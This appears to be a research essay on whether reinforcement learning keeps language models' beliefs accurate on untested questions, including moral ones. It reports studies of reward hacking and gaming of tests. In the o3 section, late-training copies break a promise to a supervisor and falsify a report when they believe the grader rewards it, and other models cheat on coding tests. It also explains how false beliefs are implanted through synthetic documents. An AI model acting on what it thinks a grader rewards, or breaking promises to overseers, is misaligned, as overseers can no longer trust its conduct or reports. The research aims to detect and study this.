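In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, places this problem within a more general one. He argues that philosophy is how people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that advanced AIs will have to do this constantly.

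Suppose a philosopher defines knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most people would hesitate to call it knowledge. The philosopher can revise the definition or reject the intuition, and keeps adjusting them until principles and judgments fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith compares familiar cases to a model's training data and unusual ones to situations outside it.

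Manipulation is his main example of a concept that AIs must extend well. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric is. An AI that could predict how a person would react to any choice of words couldn't settle the matter by asking them, because it would know that one phrasing would get a yes and another a no. Choosing a phrasing would already require a view about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

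Carlsmith divides the challenge into capability and disposition. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, since a system that surpasses humans at every kind of thinking will also be better at working out how humans would extend their concepts on reflection. The main difficulty is the disposition, or getting the system to reason that way when it decides what to do. A historian, for example, may know how a medieval judge would have decided a case without wanting to decide any case that way.

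During training, knowing how people reason about ethics helps a model predict text and please raters in many settings, but the disposition to use that reasoning affects the score only where developers score the resulting conduct. They can't score it in cases they don't understand.

Moral beliefs may be harder to correct than beliefs about other subjects without quick checks. Nobody can yet verify a forecast about 2040, but researchers can test the forecaster's method on shorter-term or older forecasts. Carlsmith argues that moral philosophy never provides feedback of this kind. Opinions may converge over time, but the consensus could still be wrong.

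The human way of extending concepts may also be only one of many. For example, there may be no single correct way to apply existing moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, yet people may care a lot that AIs do it in a way they would endorse. Carlsmith therefore suggests that teaching philosophy to an AI may be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it science. An intelligent system would have no independent reason to develop the same habits as humans.

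His expectation about capability is compatible with Dai's worry about a lag, since he allows that the capability might arrive later than people need it. His expectation also concerns the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. If moral realism is true, an AI could do that kind of philosophy perfectly and still reach false conclusions.

Carlsmith thinks developers don't need to solve ethics before building advanced AI. People can see without subtle philosophy that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives, and they recover from many philosophical mistakes. He suggests first building AIs that reliably avoid such obvious wrongs, then using them to work on the harder questions. Questions about manipulation may need answers sooner, because people will be talking to very persuasive AIs while that work is going on. For training, he would collect examples of people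 reasoning well about new cases as they arise, rather than rely mainly on academic papers.

### The optimistic case

Some writers expect training to produce AIs that are good at philosophy, even though their conclusions can't be checked in training. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that it is possible, at least in principle, to create AIs that would find correct answers to the major questions of morality. The blogger also argues that even if AIs don't find those answers, they will probably get closer than humans.

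One argument compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured a general ability to reason, which people later used for philosophy, even though selection never rewarded anyone for solving philosophical puzzles. Training that rewards success at checkable tasks might similarly produce a general ability that works on uncheckable ones.

The argument assumes that evolution gave people philosophical knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog supports this with beliefs that nobody can verify but nearly everyone accepts, such as the belief that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. These examples are persuasive, but they rely on the same preference for simple explanations that works well in science. They give less support to the claim that people are right about basic moral principles. Street and other debunkers deny that evolution had any tendency to favour true beliefs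 about those. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that reasoning might only make a thinker more consistent, without correcting mistaken starting points.

Another proposal relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers would grade a model's arguments, and developers would use the grades to train a somewhat better philosopher. That model would grade the next one, and so on. The graders would reward good reasoning rather than agreement with their own views. If different models then reached the same conclusions, this would be some evidence that the conclusions were true.

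But skill at argument may not lead to a single answer. Bentham's Bulldog raises the possibility that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian would be equally good philosophers and never agree. Models trained on much the same human text may also agree on its mistakes, just as Krestnikov's small models picked up whichever false rule their text repeated consistently. Each round of grading could then improve the arguments without correcting the shared mistakes.

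### Choosing an AI by its record

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan is arguably one from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to forming beliefs. One might rely heavily on intuition, while another might give more weight to simplicity. The developers would test them all on questions with checkable answers, such as problems in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the most accurate ones about philosophy.

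The plan makes good use of the available feedback. If a way of reasoning leads to overconfident forecasts, that is a reason to distrust it in ethics as well. Its weak point is that two AIs can reason equally well from different moral starting points. Suppose developers train four AIs, with these invented scores:

| Way of reasoning | Starting intuition about animals | Score on checkable questions |
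|---|---|---|
| Careful | Their suffering matters | 90% |
| Careful | Their suffering doesn't matter | 90% |
| Careless | Their suffering matters | 70% |
| Careless | Their suffering doesn't matter | 70% |

The test rules out both careless AIs, but it can't distinguish between the two careful ones. A larger test of the same kind wouldn't help, because the intuition about animals never affects the score. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, applied to moral beliefs.

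Bentham's Bulldog recognises this problem and suggests that training might also produce better intuitions. Human intuitions often go wrong because of known biases, such as failing to care more about a disaster that kills a thousand times as many people. A superintelligent AI probably wouldn't have these biases.

This reply works for biases that also distort judgments we can check. An AI that is insensitive to large numbers will make bad forecasts and plans, so tests can expose the fault. But believing that animal pain doesn't matter won't make an AI's forecasts wrong, as long as the AI is right about how animals and people behave.

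The post also suggests combining the views of the best AIs so that their individual peculiarities matter less. This would reduce independent errors, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken intuition that all the AIs learned from the same source. Shulman's plan provides what Griffiths and Wilkins call a Milvian bridge for methods of reasoning, but not for the intuitions that the reasoning starts from.

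### Can models judge research that is hard to check?

Successive rounds of grading depend on models recognising good work without an answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated the proposals for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

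The first round of scores was hardly usable as an answer key. Baig and colleagues found that when choosing between two proposals for the same question, researchers agreed with researchers outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for judgments that a researcher reported strong confidence in. The final test used only the 92 pairs of proposals that a confident judgment separated by at least two points. Other researchers' estimated agreement on these pairs was 77%.

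The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time at maximum effort and 48% at low effort. The lowest score was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was narrowly above chance and the other models weren't clearly better or worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they are among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

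Some failures came from how the models approached the task. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite a warning against this in the rubric they were given. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Models that saw examples of earlier judgments often looked for techniques that particular researchers liked, which is a way to predict the raters' judgments without judging the research.

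The human standard also has limits. Researchers spent 90 minutes rating and 60 minutes discussing each set of 15 proposals, or about 10 minutes per proposal. A commenter in an online discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Researchers can also agree with each other and be wrong. Suppose each researcher has a chance *a* of identifying the better proposal and they make mistakes independently. Two researchers then agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², so agreement of 77% would mean that each is right about 87% of the time. But if they share a mistaken view of what makes research valuable, they could agree just as often and be right much less often. A model that correctly disagreed with them would then lose points.

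Research proposals are an imperfect stand-in for philosophy. In TASTE, as in ethics, the only available score is human opinion. But someone could eventually run the proposed experiments and see which produced useful results, whereas no experiment will settle whether moral realism is true. In other ways philosophy may be easier for a model, because a reader can check whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, while a proposal's value depends on guesses about what will work. A poor score on TASTE fits Dai's expectation of a lag, but it doesn't measure moral or philosophical competence.

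Models do much better when experimental results determine their score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The best human experts needed 2.3 times as much experimental computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same results (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37).

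Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar split in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they report that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

TasteVal and TASTE differ in their tasks as well as their scoring. In TasteVal, a model worked on a problem someone else had chosen and could learn from each experiment before designing the next. In TASTE, it had to make a single judgment about research that nobody had done yet.

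## Does accuracy on tested questions spread to untested ones?

A model that gets better at mathematics may also get better at ethics, even if no one scores its answers about ethics. If accuracy spreads like this, training corrects far more beliefs than it tests. One reason to expect this is that a model uses the same reasoning abilities on every question. Another is that beliefs are connected, so a false one may contradict a true one.

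### The argument from shared reasoning

RL on mathematics rewards a model for solving new problems, which requires breaking them into steps, checking each step, noticing when two results conflict and dropping an approach that isn't working. The same habits help with judging whether a company keeps logs or whether a moral argument is valid. If training improves these habits, it can improve beliefs that no reward tested.

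Some earlier results suggest that accuracy can spread to untested questions. The agent with the robot arm learned about joint speeds, even though its reward never measured them. Better calibration also partly carried over to new subjects.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by training copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved mathematics problems, and a simple rule checked its answers. Another answered open-ended requests, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored its responses without correct answers to compare them with.

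| Test | Before RL | RL on mathematics | RL on open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Conversation (Arena-Hard) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Mathematics training greatly improved programming, and training on open-ended requests improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. The mathematics gains came mainly from better reasoning rather than better formatting. This is good evidence that some reasoning ability is shared across these tasks.

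The gains in conversation were large but incomplete. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3% and 65.0% on the two conversation tests, so more checkable questions alone don't seem to close the gap. Earlier, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) found that models trained mainly on mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower on conversation and creative writing than models trained on everyday requests.

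The conversation scores show how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to a reference model's. They don't measure accuracy. A model could raise its score by being clearer or more helpful without correcting any false beliefs.

Better reasoning can't supply a fact that a model never learned. Bhaskar and colleagues' training raised four models' average conversation scores by 16 to 25 points, but their scores on PopQA, a test of little-known facts, changed by between −0.2 and +1.5 points.

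### Mixed results from similar training

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. For most of them, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. In a controlled experiment, however, RL on mathematics alone improved a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a wide range of other tests.

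In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later trained the same base model on problems from the same collection, and trained a Gemma model. Each cell below shows the percentage scores before and after RL on mathematics.

| Test | Qwen3-14B (Huan and colleagues) | Qwen3-14B (Cheng and colleagues) | Gemma-3-12B (Cheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced science | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
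| Questions about a passage | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Recognising invented information | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

The last row is the most relevant to false beliefs, and there training helped in one of the two Qwen3 experiments but not in the other. The groups probably also tested the models differently, since even the untrained model's common-sense scores differ by almost 18 points between the experiments. All five tests have answer keys, so accuracy doesn't reliably spread even to other questions that researchers can check.

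Cheng and colleagues suggest as an explanation that a model has several strategies for solving problems, and RL changes how often it uses each one. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from the original Qwen3 model with 16 from the trained one. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

In a simplified mathematical model, RL provably ends up keeping only the strategies that the training problems support most strongly, in the same proportions to each other as before. Suppose an AI system calculates in 50% of its answers, works through cases in 30% and weighs competing considerations in 20%. If the training problems support calculating and working through cases equally, those two rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, and weighing considerations falls to zero. The system improves on new questions that require working through cases and fails on those that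 require weighing considerations. Real training doesn't normally go this far, but the example shows how a shared reasoning process can get worse at some questions as it gets better at others.

### Does skill at mathematics predict moral reasoning?

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer key, so *MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning instead of its conclusion. Experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, such as which considerations good reasoning should mention. Models' results on mathematics, programming and science tests did not predict their MoReBench scores.

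This benchmark result counts against the idea that moral reasoning improves automatically along with mathematics. But the benchmark compares different models, not one model before and after training. Results also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that even some smaller models reason well about moral questions under better conditions.

A high score on MoReBench can show that a model reasons carefully, but not that its moral beliefs are true. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions about the same dilemmas, the two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55. The benchmark is designed to allow this. Better reasoning might still give a model the capability for philosophy that Carlsmith expects.

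### The argument from connected beliefs

In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that facts are connected in more ways than a liar can foresee. Someone who falsely claims to have been on a business trip may have to invent a client, then a reason why nobody can telephone the boss. A geologist told that a pebble came from a particular beach may notice that it is the wrong kind of rock or not worn enough.

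The essay is about lying to other people, but the argument extends to false beliefs. Suppose a model believes that its company keeps no logs. That belief conflicts with what the model knows about how companies investigate security breaches and settle billing disputes. The more a model knows, and the better it reasons, the more conflicts like this it can find. Every belief that training makes accurate could help the model find a false one, even if no reward depends directly on the false belief.

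Some facts have few detectable connections to anything else, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that some lies are never discovered. In the version of the pebble story in a related essay, *Dark Side Epistemology*, someone lies to a geologist that a pebble from a driveway came from a beach. He added a correction from a geologist, who had pointed out that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so even an expert couldn't have caught the lie. A commenter on the first essay noted that a pebble would look much the same under a very different law of gravity, because other forces hold it together.

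### Removing a contradiction by spreading the error

Detecting a contradiction isn't enough to determine which belief a model should give up. According to a summary of *Dark Side Epistemology*, a convincing lie may require further lies about particular facts, general laws or even how to reason. A model can similarly make its beliefs consistent by changing true ones to fit a false one.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that its company keeps no logs, which is false. It then reads an accurate document that describes the logs. Before noticing the conflict, it would have given the document a 70% chance of being accurate. The belief and the document can't both be right, which leaves three possibilities:

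- no logs, and the document is wrong: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
- logs, and the document is right: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07
- logs, but the document is wrong about something else: 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03

These add up to 0.37, so the model should now be 73% sure that there are no logs (0.27/0.37). This false belief has weakened only a little, while the model's confidence in the document has fallen from 70% to 19%, even though the document is accurate. More documents of the same quality would change the result.

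| Independent documents describing the logs | Confidence that there are no logs | Confidence in each document |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 70% |
| 1 | 73% | 19% |
| 2 | 45% | 39% |
| 3 | 20% | 56% |
| 5 | 2% | 69% |

A model corrects a false belief when the belief conflicts with many independent pieces of evidence. If it conflicts with only one or two, the error can survive and spread. The model must also see the evidence as independent. A model that decides it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, can dismiss all of the evidence for that one reason.

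The calculation assumes that the model compares the belief with the evidence. If the model uses one belief when writing code and another when answering questions, it may never compare the two.

### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can test these possibilities by giving a model a false belief and seeing what happens to it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues did this with synthetic document finetuning. They began with a detailed description of a world in which a false statement is true. A language model then planned, wrote and revised varied documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't keep raising the subject in unrelated conversations.

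They then measured the depth of the belief in three ways:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the belief in related tasks. A model that has learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F might write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** whether the belief survives challenges, such as a debate with another model or an instruction to reason from first principles because some of its training was false.
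- **Internal representation:** whether the model's internal activity for the false statement resembles its activity for true ones. The researchers measured this with probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish true from false statements using that activity.

The results depended on how plausible the statement was.

| Kind of false statement | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Behaved like learned knowledge, and even the strictest probes couldn't detect it |
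| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Behaved much like learned knowledge, though the strictest probes detected two of five |
| Technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually survived challenges, but the strictest probes could detect it |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under criticism |

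The strictest probes were part of a separate experiment on a smaller model. The model may still believe a statement that the probes detect, since the probes may be responding to unusual wording in the invented documents.

The pattern fits the calculation about logs. An inverse cube law conflicts with far more of what a model knows than a claim about a golfer's career decision does. So connected beliefs protected the models from some errors, but mostly from the least plausible ones.

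The gravity example also shows an error spreading to some tasks but not others. The false law influenced a model's estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. The model also used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six false beliefs in Qwen3-32B and asked it to think critically, for varying lengths of time, about possible contradictions. No method of making it think longer consistently weakened the beliefs. One answer included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current reasoning training gives models no incentive to criticise their deeply held beliefs.

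This is strong evidence that a capable reasoner can keep a false belief even after looking for contradictions. It is weaker evidence about ordinary errors, because the invented documents included supporting details and sometimes explained away conflicts in advance. The thinking tests also don't show whether further RL on other subjects would gradually remove the beliefs.

### A belief about oneself that changes other behaviour

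Training can also instil a belief that the training text rarely names. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained copies of ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. For each event, another model wrote six reactions, each from the point of view of someone with a different belief about themselves: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, incapable or capable. Each copy was trained on about 343 reactions written from one of these beliefs, and at most 1.2% of those reactions contained words naming the belief.

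Wu and colleagues then tested the copies on kinds of questions that weren't in the training, such as what they would remember about an event or how they would explain it. Each question offered six replies, one for each belief. Before training, models chose the reply for any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, they chose the reply that matched their training 31% to 41% of the time. Training on emotionally neutral reactions didn't produce this effect.

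The belief also affected unrelated tasks. In five sets of trained models, the copies trained as "incapable" and "capable" answered about the same number of factual questions correctly when they had to choose an answer. When "I don't know" was also an option, the incapable copies chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the capable copies on questions that both had answered correctly. The incapable copies were also more likely to give up after being told an answer was wrong.

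Here an error in how a model described its reactions spread to how it used its knowledge. The model kept most of its knowledge but still had a low opinion of its own ability. Positive beliefs also spread, so whether the model rated itself high or low depended on the training examples rather than on what it could do.

Believing they were unlovable had no clear effect on the models' behaviour, and all the shifts shrank when the researchers gave the models a different role. "Belief" here means a consistent pattern of responses, and the researchers do not claim that the models felt incapable.

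### Playing a character without sharing its beliefs

Making false statements doesn't always change what a model believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models to speak as historical people such as Charles Darwin, then examined false statements those people would have accepted. One was that light travels through an invisible substance, the luminiferous aether.

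Researchers compared ordinary role-play training with a more intensive method that also trains a model to describe itself as the character. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

The researchers used probes to measure how far each kind of training moved false statements towards true ones in the model's internal activity. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also had the model make a false claim, challenged the claim, and separately asked the model questions whose answers depended on it.

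| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Movement towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Intensive character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Role-play mostly changed what the model said. The model spoke convincingly as Darwin but usually backed down when challenged, sometimes while staying in character. Its own beliefs about science remained largely accurate, so its false statements had little effect on them.

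Intensive character training went further and made the model 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern truths that its character would have rejected.

In the misaligned model, error spread well beyond the training examples. Statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible moved furthest towards "true" (+0.28), while neutral statements barely moved. The model also defended false claims more often than ordinary true ones (56% to 35%), so it wasn't refusing to back down about everything.

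The rows aren't fully comparable, because the characters and the misaligned model were tested on different false claims. The probes may also respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds. Among the role-play models, a statement's probe score only weakly predicted whether a model would defend it, with an average correlation of 0.21.

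## How can one find out which beliefs training keeps accurate?

Accuracy spreads from tested questions to only some untested ones, so researchers have to check particular beliefs. They can trace whether the score depends on a belief, change the belief, follow it through training, compare different models, or remove the reward from a whole subject.

### Trace whether the score depends on the belief

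Developers can apply this test before training a model. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which points stand for the model's decision, the score and the relevant facts. An arrow from one point to another means that the first affects the second. An arrow from a fact to the decision means that the model has that fact as input before it decides.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves rules for reading an agent's incentives from these diagrams. One rule concerns whether a fact has *value of information*, meaning that seeing it before deciding raises the best average score the agent can achieve. One can check this by adding an arrow from the fact to the decision, then asking whether the fact would still help predict the score for someone who already knew the decision and everything else the agent can see. If it wouldn't, the agent gains nothing by knowing the fact.

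In one example, a university uses a program to predict new students' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the high school affects the grades, but gender affects neither. Only the high school therefore has value of information. Knowing a student's race adds nothing once the program knows the high school, but it would help if the university hid the high school from the program.

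A coding model's diagram has a path to the reward from the order of a function's arguments, but normally none from the monitor.

If every training task comes with the library's documentation, the model can look up the order of the arguments instead of remembering it. It could then misremember the whole library without losing any reward, and make mistakes when someone asks for a program without supplying the documentation.

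The test is reliable only if the diagram is accurate. Developers know how their automatic checks work, but they may not know what a human rater or a grading model responds to. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

A negative result is also more certain than a positive one. If a correct diagram shows that a fact has no value of information, that holds whatever the exact numbers are. When the diagram shows that a fact could have value, whether it does depends on the numbers. For example, a weather forecast could help a delivery agent, but it has no value if the agent would take the same road in any weather.

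### Why a belief can affect the score and still be wrong

Training may never correct a false belief that lowers reward, because the model may never produce the right answer. If GRPO samples eight answers to a question and each has a 10% chance of being right, at least one is right 57% of the time. If each has a 0.1% chance, at least one is right only 0.8% of the time, so training almost never has a right answer to reinforce.

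*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem in RL on factual questions. The method failed on SimpleQA, where the models' initial accuracy was close to zero. It also failed on an easier set of questions when answers had to match the reference exactly, which made rewards much rarer.

Training can also reward an error, as it did for the model that always named appendicitis. A belief can be true throughout training but false afterwards, such as the belief that a grader is always present.

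A belief that never affects the score can still be right, because the system learned it from accurate text or reached it through reasoning that other tasks rewarded. Tracing the score shows whether reward would correct an error in a belief, but it doesn't show whether the belief is wrong.

### Change the belief and see what else changes

Researchers can train two copies of a model on invented documents that support opposite beliefs, then give both copies the same tasks. If the copies earn different scores on the training tasks, the score depends on the belief. If they earn the same scores but behave differently elsewhere, the belief matters and reward isn't correcting it.

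A lower score doesn't prove that the original belief was true. The agent that was wrong about both its meeting and its journey would arrive late if someone corrected only its belief about the journey.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI used opposite beliefs to study how models respond to their graders. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what users and developers want, ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave identically.

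The researchers used synthetic document finetuning to implant a false belief about what the grader preferred. If they had stated the preference in the prompt, a capable model might have disbelieved it, or recognised a test and done what it thought the real evaluator wanted.

### Why one implanted belief is not enough

Suppose the documents convince a model that the grader rewards Python list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list, over longer loops. If the model starts writing comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions and be writing them for the users. Højmark and colleagues call this inference *belief transfer*.

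Belief transfer spoiled the early experiments. Each of several models was trained to please one known party, but its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, one model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership was then trained on documents in which EU law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

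The solution was to set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other copy learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is the first copy's rate of comprehensions minus the second copy's. These invented figures show how it works:

| What the model does | Comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users prefer loops | Comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader prefers loops | Grader gap |
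|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 20% | +70 points |
| Follows users | 20% | 90% | −70 points |
| Ignores both | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The documents say that users want the opposite of what the grader rewards, so a model that assumes the two match no longer causes confusion. Højmark and colleagues mostly reported the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between a rate and one minus that rate. This avoids understating changes when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

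The documents for each party were similar in number, length and tone. They described only what the parties preferred, not how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. The researchers tested cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with users' preferences, those of OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional EU law. They also tested two other style choices, one of which was between single and double quotation marks.

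Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader, and partly to weak training in the new role.

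### How o3 came to depend on its beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four saved copies of o3 from a capabilities-focused RL run without safety training. They made 36 finetuned versions of each copy, covering every pair of parties, style choice and direction, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all the tasks, the grader gap was larger in the late copies than in the early ones, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so RL had not simply made the model more responsive to any party it read about. The grader gap clearly grew on short Python tasks, but the results were mixed on a set of longer, more realistic programming exercises.

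The researchers next tested honesty with a task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but can't finish the job without it. The documents describe a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished |
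|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late copy's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Its 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents. The early copy broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. The comparison between the two sets is therefore more informative than the rates themselves. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, produced a similar pattern.

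One alternative explanation is that the late copy was better at using what it had read. All the copies recalled the documents about equally well when asked directly, but later copies mentioned them more often while working. The researchers therefore repeated the coding-style analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly. The average grader gap still grew, although few of the early copy's responses met this condition. Longer reasoning didn't explain the growth either.

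Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also showed larger gaps. Over training that rewarded such cheating, the average grader gap in the use of comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, another open model.

### What the study shows about beliefs that guide behaviour

A belief can strongly guide behaviour without being true. The late copy of o3 acted on the implanted beliefs even though they were false. RL had increased the influence of its beliefs about the grader, so an error in those beliefs could do more harm.

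When a real grader is scoring a model, mistakes about whether a grader is present and what it rewards usually lower the model's reward. Højmark and colleagues expect continued training to reduce these mistakes. This is plausible for mistakes about the graders used in training, but not for the mistaken belief that a grader is always present.

*Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* measured o3's behaviour, not whether the changed beliefs would have lowered its score in the original training. Anthropic came closer to measuring that with Claude Fable 5. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper quotes the results from the model's system card. Anthropic weakened the internal activity associated with awareness of a grader while the model worked on training tasks with easily exploited graders. The reward fell, and so did some habits of style and presentation that graders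 encouraged. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misconduct. The lower reward suggests that the score depended on awareness of the grader, although the intervention may also have disrupted other processes.

If changing a belief has no effect, the result can be misleading, because either the belief doesn't matter or the model may not have recalled it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method extensively before the results were reliable, and models sometimes failed to use an implanted belief in complicated tasks. The training might also have unintended effects. In the online discussion, one of the researchers expected that more capable models might recognise invented documents as false.

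The evidence about o3 also comes from a single RL run and mostly short tasks, so the growth may be different in other models.

### Follow the belief through training

If developers save copies of a model throughout training, researchers can ask each copy the same questions and see when its answers change. If a belief becomes more accurate as reward rises, training may be keeping it accurate, whereas a belief is drifting if it changes with the training data regardless of the truth.

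In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' positions on 11 subjects, including immigration and abortion. They asked each saved copy of a model 550 questions, five times each, and another model classified the answers as supporting, opposing or neutral.

Supervised training on example answers changed the models' positions quickly. Training one small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a collection of artificial examples, hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

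Later preference training usually had less effect, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the values differed clearly, preference training could change the models' stated values. Those values therefore depended on which examples the developers chose, and nothing in the process checked whether any position was correct.

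A model's knowledge of facts can change too. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model at regular intervals during pretraining, using questions about little-known facts. The model kept learning some facts and forgetting others throughout, so a single test at the end would miss many of these changes.

The main weakness of this method is that a model can change its report without losing the belief. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model new facts one after another. The model stopped giving some of the earlier facts in answer to any question, and often gave the newest one instead. Yet it kept, on average, about 69% of the log-probability that training had added to statements of those earlier facts. Researchers should therefore measure more than the model's answers.

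If a belief becomes more accurate while reward rises, that doesn't prove that reward caused the improvement. The training text may have improved, or the model may have become better at understanding the question.

### Compare independently trained models

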